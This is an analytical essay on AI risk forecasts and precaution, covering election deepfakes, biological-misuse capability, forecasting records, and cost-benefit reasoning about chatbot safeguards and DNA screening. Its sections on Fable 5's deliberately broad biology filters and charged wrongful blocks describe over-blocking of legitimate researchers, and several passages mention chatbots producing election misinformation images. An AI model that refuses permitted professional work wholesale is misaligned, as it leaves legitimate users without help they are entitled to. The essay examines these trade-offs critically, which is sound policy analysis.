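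OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was premature for that model but reasonable for the technology. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and try to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said legitimate outlets had published some of the copy. This closely matches what OpenAI described in 2019, but it happened seven years later and with a far more capable model. OpenAI didn't say when this would happen, so people can still dispute whether the warning was wrong or just early.

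### The elections of 2024

The predictions about elections were bolder and concerned events with set dates. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), by the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, quotes forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. It also reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

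In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan review 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, from a list kept by *WIRED*. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimate that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

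This applies the marginal-risk test to real cases and finds that the added risk is small. But the two researchers had predicted this result and judged the intent and costs themselves. A list of known fakes also leaves out any that fooled everyone. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* fairly criticizes both sides, because the alarm rested on very little evidence and researchers still measure the effects poorly.

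Simon and Altay explain the failed predictions mainly by how hard it is to persuade voters of anything. In one experiment they cite, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, which barely affected turnout. Fakes compete for the same scarce attention, and people mostly accept the ones that match what they already believe. AI made fakes easier to produce, but a shortage of them had never been the main obstacle to persuading voters.

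Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned that the calm of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". The November 2026 US midterms were a tougher test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies they spent only about $60,000 in the earlier cycle, so 2024 had hardly tested paid AI advertising.

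About 90% of the 2026 ads came from groups linked to the Republicans, who then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the ads, but the outcome is hard to reconcile with the comparison to an atomic bomb.

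The predicted harm didn't follow even though the ability to do it was widely available, so safeguards don't deserve much of the credit. Before the midterms, researchers asked chatbots for election misinformation, and several produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

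### What Amodei told the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that the models of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps toward a biological attack, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said that extrapolating two to three years ahead suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if developers and governments did not put appropriate guardrails in place. People often remember this more careful claim as a prediction that AI would enable biological attacks within that period.

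The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Models did become much better at biology, though not evenly. In December 2025, Pannu (2025) told a House committee that reasoning models had improved significantly in two years but did not yet outperform human experts on Humanity's Last Exam. In June 2026, teams that included biologists still produced attack plans with critical gaps when they used Anthropic's best model. That September, shortly after the period ended, Anthropic judged that a model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training, which is a lower bar than providing "all the missing pieces". On the published evidence, Amodei was right about the direction of progress, but his timing was somewhat too early.

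The absence of an attack doesn't refute him, because he predicted only that people would be able to carry one out if guardrails were missing. That condition also makes his forecast hard to test. Companies did add guardrails to their chatbots, so he can say the guardrails prevented attacks. But they can't explain why there has been no known attack using an open-weight model, a danger he also raised.

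"Substantial risk" is a problem for anyone trying to keep score. Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose the event doesn't happen. The score is 0.04 if "substantial" meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Amodei's supporters and critics can therefore agree on every fact and still grade him very differently.

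He was less emphatic about hacking, listing it among areas where he suspected "similar misuse may be possible". Yet this is the warning that has clearly come true, since AI now carries out most steps in some real intrusions. Many forecasters also underestimated AI's hacking ability. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but the one for a hacking benchmark was 20 percentage points too low.

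### Why faster progress doesn't vindicate forecasts of harm

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

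The biggest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

At least one group of forecasters did well. In the survey Epoch AI describes, the median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. So "almost everyone" is a little strong, but the errors Todd found were mostly in one direction.

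This record is evidence against dismissing warnings on the grounds that the technology would stall. It doesn't show that the warnings of harm were right, because every forecast Todd scored concerned ability, revenue or use, rather than deaths, attacks or stolen elections. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, so models can improve much faster than expected without quickly changing the economy.

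A simple formula shows how much Todd's finding should change a forecast of harm:

P(harm by 2030) = P(ability by 2030) × P(harm by 2030, given the ability)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone put the chance of a dangerous ability at 25% and the chance of a catastrophe, given that ability, at 4%, so their forecast of catastrophe was 1%. If the ability has since arrived, the forecast should rise to 4%, or slightly more because attackers have extra years to use it. That is a serious increase, but the 4% depends on how many people want to attack, what else stops them and how well defences work, and scores on a mathematics test don't help estimate any of these.

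The best-known doomer forecast shows the same split. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development until it far surpasses people. Todd reports that things have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

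*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) treats the *AI 2027* scenario as a claim that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That overstates the scenario, which Todd describes as the course of events its authors think most likely, and which can still be far from certain. But El Louadi is right that the argument is a chain in which AI rapidly improves itself, then becomes superintelligent, then turns out to have lethal aims. Events so far are mainly evidence about the start of that chain, and accurate revenue forecasts are almost no evidence about whether AI will have lethal aims.

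### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics have long said that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

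The two researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

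Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. People in every group thought these immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051), which was important because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance would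 produce.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightened public forgets about present harms. They are weaker evidence about legislators, editors and funders, who can worry equally about deepfakes and extinction but have a fixed number of hearings, pages and grants to divide between them. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines immediately after people read them, which may differ from the effect of three years of coverage.

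### Persuasion, trust and imitation

A blunt warning of extinction can change minds quickly, at least among people new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

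The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group, so the numbers are weak evidence about the public. The difference between newcomers and experts may mean that experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account, or that the case is more persuasive to people who don't know the counterarguments.

After the event, the share of people who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. This is a small hint that higher risk estimates didn't make them fatalistic, though agreeing with a statement in a lecture hall takes no effort. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the story involves them. They tested messages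 on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They aim to mobilise the public, so their advice covers which messages work and doesn't address whether those messages are true.

Warnings about fakes can damage trust in things that are real. In 2024, after months of such warnings, a claim spread online that photos of the crowds at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, although thousands of people had been there. The Atlantic Council (2024) links this to the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest public figures gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. This one case doesn't show how often warnings have that effect. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies in 40 countries which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If so, a campaign that teaches people to doubt everything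 they see could easily do more harm than the fakes.

The evidence on imitation is the most limited. CSET warned that believing chatbots make biological weapons easier to produce could be enough to attract new attackers. By 2025 such claims had been in the headlines for two years, yet nobody on Allen's list of that year's attackers appears to have tried a biological weapon. The list covers only five cases, so this is mildly reassuring at best.

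### The argument about tone

Mowshowitz defends blunt warnings in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025). He argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others, so warning about extinction doesn't detract from efforts against present harms. He cites Hoes and Gilardi's result but strongly objects to Hoes calling extinction risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. He points out that the phrase suggests any bias she had ran against the finding, which makes the finding more credible.

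Honesty is another reason to talk about extinction. People who think it is likely would mislead the public if they talked only about deepfakes because deepfakes poll better. *Nature* complained in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that a danger this large deserves public discussion even if its probability is small. But honesty also requires people to state their uncertainty as bluntly as their fear, and a headline rarely has room for both.

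On the other side, Gary Marcus argued in 2026 that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. In biosecurity, people who reject talk of extinction may also reject sound advice that comes with it, such as screening DNA orders. Katelyn Jetelina's newsletter of September 2026, which Portside republished, asks before it gets to biology whether the talk of doom is accurate, a ploy to raise AI companies' value before they sell shares, or a distraction from AI's unpopular effects. Jetelina guesses that the answer is "somewhere in the middle of it all", but a less patient reader might well decide it is a ploy and stop reading before the biology.

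So far there is little sign that this has reduced support for biosecurity measures much. ITIF rejects the alarm and still wants stronger biosecurity rules. Marrogi accuses the AI companies of "theater", but objects to their proposed laws because of what they would do to biotechnology and to competition with China, not because of talk about extinction. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test the effect directly by having half the participants read that AI might kill us all, then showing all of them the same proposal for DNA screening.

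## Is "we cannot rule it out" a good reason to act?

"We cannot rule it out" is a good enough reason for a precaution that has small downsides and is easy to reverse, but a poor reason for one with large downsides, because the phrase applies to a danger with a 0.01% chance of being real as well as one with a 40% chance. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biology safeguards as a precaution, probably with modest downsides. Anthropic's 2026 safeguards are broader and hinder legitimate biologists more, though the evidence of danger has also become stronger.

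### How the companies decided in 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 all its models had Level 2 protections, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their files against opportunistic thieves. Level 3, or ASL-3, added much tighter security and filters that check conversations as they happen.

A model needs the next level of protection if it has reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic hasn't yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Doubt is therefore a reason for more protection, but the rule doesn't require certainty that a model is below the threshold. For example, Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could stay at Level 2.

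Anthropic couldn't reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and applied them anyway. It presented this as a voluntary step, although its own rule, as worded, may have required it. It also said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

Anthropic also had a reason to act that didn't depend on whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Acting early gave it time to test and improve the protections "before we needed them". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its full account, says that upcoming models faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold".

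OpenAI's "High" rating is for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its coming models to reach that level. It promised strong safeguards before releasing any that did, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. The company said it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. Few people would disagree, but a company can refuse to wait for an attack and still wait for evidence from a laboratory trial.

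OpenAI took a "precautionary approach" when it rated ChatGPT Agent "High" that July. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even without proof of danger. This position is consistent if the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm they might prevent.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards seem to have had fairly small downsides. The company aimed its filters at extended help with weapons and didn't try to block single facts that anyone could look up. It reported "moderate" extra computing costs and warned that the filters might occasionally block legitimate questions.

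### Were the 2025 safeguards needless?

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that tests of its 2025 models, including Opus 4, "clearly showed" they were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A sceptic could quote this as an admission that the safeguards had been unnecessary.

But Anthropic had aimed those safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons. A model can lack the information to help an expert with new research and still provide a great deal that a novice doesn't know. The remark is also consistent with Anthropic's ruling out, in May 2025, the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

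Active Site's laboratory trial is the best evidence about novices, but it was too imprecise to show how much mid-2025 models helped them. So it is still unclear whether the 2025 safeguards prevented anything.

Even if a better trial showed that Opus 4 was harmless, the decision could have been right on the evidence available in May 2025. The trial would be a reason to start from a lower estimate of the risk next time.

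### Broader limits in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it explained that the alternative was to delay the launch for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the filter.

The limits are still wide after the August changes. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.2, describes them as "intentionally broad". They block a large fraction of the questions that Anthropic considers dual use, including questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. The company advises against using Fable for professional biology.

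Anthropic has justified these limits in two different ways. In August it claimed that the danger exists, saying its assessments showed that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to someone trying to build a weapon. In September it said only that the evidence for today's models was "no longer certain" and that it could no longer give the assurance it had given about older ones, which is a version of "we cannot rule it out".

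The published trials could support either answer. Teams using Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, reported real help, but their plans still had critical gaps.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a stronger precaution and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) includes the full statement. In 2025 the company had doubted whether a model was dangerous enough to need strong filters, but it now doubted that its filters were adequate.

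Amodei's statement isn't specifically about biology, since misuse filters also cover hacking, and he didn't say which filters fell short. The statement is also separate from the six-week training delay he announced in the same essay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed training mainly to secure the model's files and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

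### When precaution pays

A company deciding whether to add safeguards can make two mistakes. It can guard against a danger that isn't there, or ignore one that is. This table gives an invented cost for each outcome, in expected deaths a year:

| | The model can't help attackers | The model can help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 50 | 1,050 |
| Safeguards off | 0 | 5,000 |

The safeguards cause the 50 deaths by delaying medical research. If the model is dangerous, they also reduce deaths from attacks from 5,000 to 1,000. The remaining 1,000 deaths occur because some attackers get past the safeguards or use another model.

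Precaution pays when the chance of danger, *p*, is greater than the cost of the safeguards divided by the deaths they would prevent if the danger were real:

p > 50 / (5,000 − 1,000) = 1.25%

With these numbers, a company that thought there was a 5% chance that its model was dangerous should add the safeguards, although the model would probably turn out to be safe. If the company put the chance at 0.1%, it should not add them, even though it couldn't rule the danger out.

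The break-even point moves a long way when the costs change:

| Situation | Deaths from delayed research | Attack deaths prevented if the danger is real | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 50 | 4,000 | 1.25% |
| Broad filter that blocks most biologists | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| Narrow filter, but most attackers can switch to another model | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Broad filter, and most attackers can switch | 1,000 | 200 | Never pays |

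The last two rows are the strongest argument against relying on chatbot filters alone. If a capable open-weight model is available, one company's filters may prevent little harm, however dangerous its own model is. Many defenders of precaution say more about how terrible an attack would be than about how many attacks the precaution would stop.

The 5,000 deaths in the first table are already discounted for the low chance of an attack in any given year. Replacing that figure with the full death toll of a pandemic would make almost any precaution look worthwhile. If the cell held a million deaths and safeguards still prevented four-fifths of them, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.006%.

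Amodei wrote in November that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. A company that demanded zero risk could never release a model or loosen a filter.

One reason to act early is that too much caution can be easier to correct than too little. Anthropic took about two months to loosen a filter that had been too strict, but fixing the effects of too little caution could take much longer. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The pessimist* (2026), Amodei worries that capable models may let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He was responding to a letter about open-weight models, and his point applies most strongly to them because nobody can undo their release.

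A precaution is also easier to defend if the company uses the time to find out whether it is needed. Take the broad filter from the second table, with attackers unable to switch, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Expected deaths are 500 a year with the filter off and 1,100 with it on. If a perfect test could show whether the model was dangerous, the company could use the filter only when necessary, and expected deaths would fall to 200. Real tests are far from perfect, but Active Site's trial cost only $1.9 million, which is little compared with the harm that could result from either choice.

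In February Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things. That argument supports Anthropic staying in business, but it doesn't show whether any particular filter does more good than harm. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the filter blocks honest users, how often it misses dangerous requests and how easily attackers can get help elsewhere.

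### What honest biologists pay

After the 85% cut in August, Fable 5's filter would still catch roughly 15% of biology questions if the first version caught nearly all of them and Anthropic's tests resembled ordinary use.

The number of blocked questions understates how much the limits hinder legitimate work, because the remaining blocks mostly affect professionals. A student can now ask Fable how cells divide, but a chemist often can't use it to design a drug. Anthropic expected the original limits to be "frustrating for legitimate biology users", but imposed them anyway because misuse could be catastrophic.

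According to the help page, the filter checks files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a scientific paper that a biologist uploads can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has produced any answer, even if the block is a mistake, but it doesn't charge for blocked hacking requests. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that wrongful blocks are rarer in biology than in hacking.

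Blocked users still get some help, because their requests usually go to Opus 5. Researchers therefore lose only the difference between what the two models can do. The fallback also makes the block less protective, because Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application.

Scientists outside biology are better off. On 27 August Anthropic offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said it would still limit those working in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. Until then, its programme of free credits for scientists had mostly supported biology. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much research the blocks have delayed, and the number of blocked requests isn't enough to work one out.

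Trusted-user programmes are the main attempt to reduce this burden. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives vetted professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards. It has also worked with the US government on giving life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants by late August.

After examining its five cases of worrying research, Anthropic decided that such programmes were "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biology help. Good vetting moves a company from the second table's broad filter towards its narrow one, because fewer honest researchers lose access.

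Vetting doesn't help everyone equally. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, NTI asked how vetting would ensure that qualified researchers got suitable access. An established laboratory can prove what it does more easily than a student or a new company, and researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service can't apply at all. Some of them may be the legitimate scientists who now hide their location.

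### Measures that help whoever is right

Some measures are worthwhile even if chatbots add nothing to the danger. Suppose a disease-monitoring programme does harm equivalent to losing 50 lives a year but saves 200 by catching natural outbreaks early. Its net benefit is equivalent to 150 lives a year whether or not AI is dangerous, so its break-even chance is zero.

| Measure | Benefit if chatbots add no risk | Legal status |
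|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Obstructs attackers who don't use AI | Many US suppliers do it only voluntarily, and a bill before Congress would require it |
| Disease surveillance | Gives earlier warning of natural outbreaks | International rules require it, but without penalties |
| Government review of frontier models | Could show which safeguards are unnecessary | Voluntary in the United States |

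DNA screening is useful even without AI, because some risk of an attack existed before chatbots. In Righetti's model, that risk was about 2,000 expected deaths a year, so screening that stopped a tenth of attacks would prevent about 200 of them. When OpenAI warned about its own coming models, it agreed that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. Screening strengthens that barrier, which many sceptics think matters most.

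Voluntary screening has the same weakness as voluntary safeguards on chatbots, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. If 34 of 38 suppliers screened every order perfectly, an attacker could still use the other four. A legal requirement could therefore achieve much more than persuading a few more companies to screen. It wouldn't stop a state that makes its own DNA, and Marrogi's objection that the proposed laws would burden biotechnology companies deserves an answer. But screening applies to a much narrower activity than asking a chatbot about biology.

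Disease surveillance is useful whether an outbreak comes from a state, a lone attacker or nature. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to be able to detect outbreaks and to report those that could spread abroad. Making surveillance work well is harder than requiring it, as BioWatch's false alarms show.

Sceptics, too, should want governments to review models, because an independent finding that a model gives attackers little help would be a strong argument for loosening its filters. Bettelheim and Owens describe a complaint by university researchers that developers often release new biological design tools without basic safety assessments. So a review that covered only chatbots would miss the systems that many specialists worry about more.

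Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, which goes further than the current voluntary consultations with federal officials. But this access is also voluntary, and no law requires a competitor to offer it.
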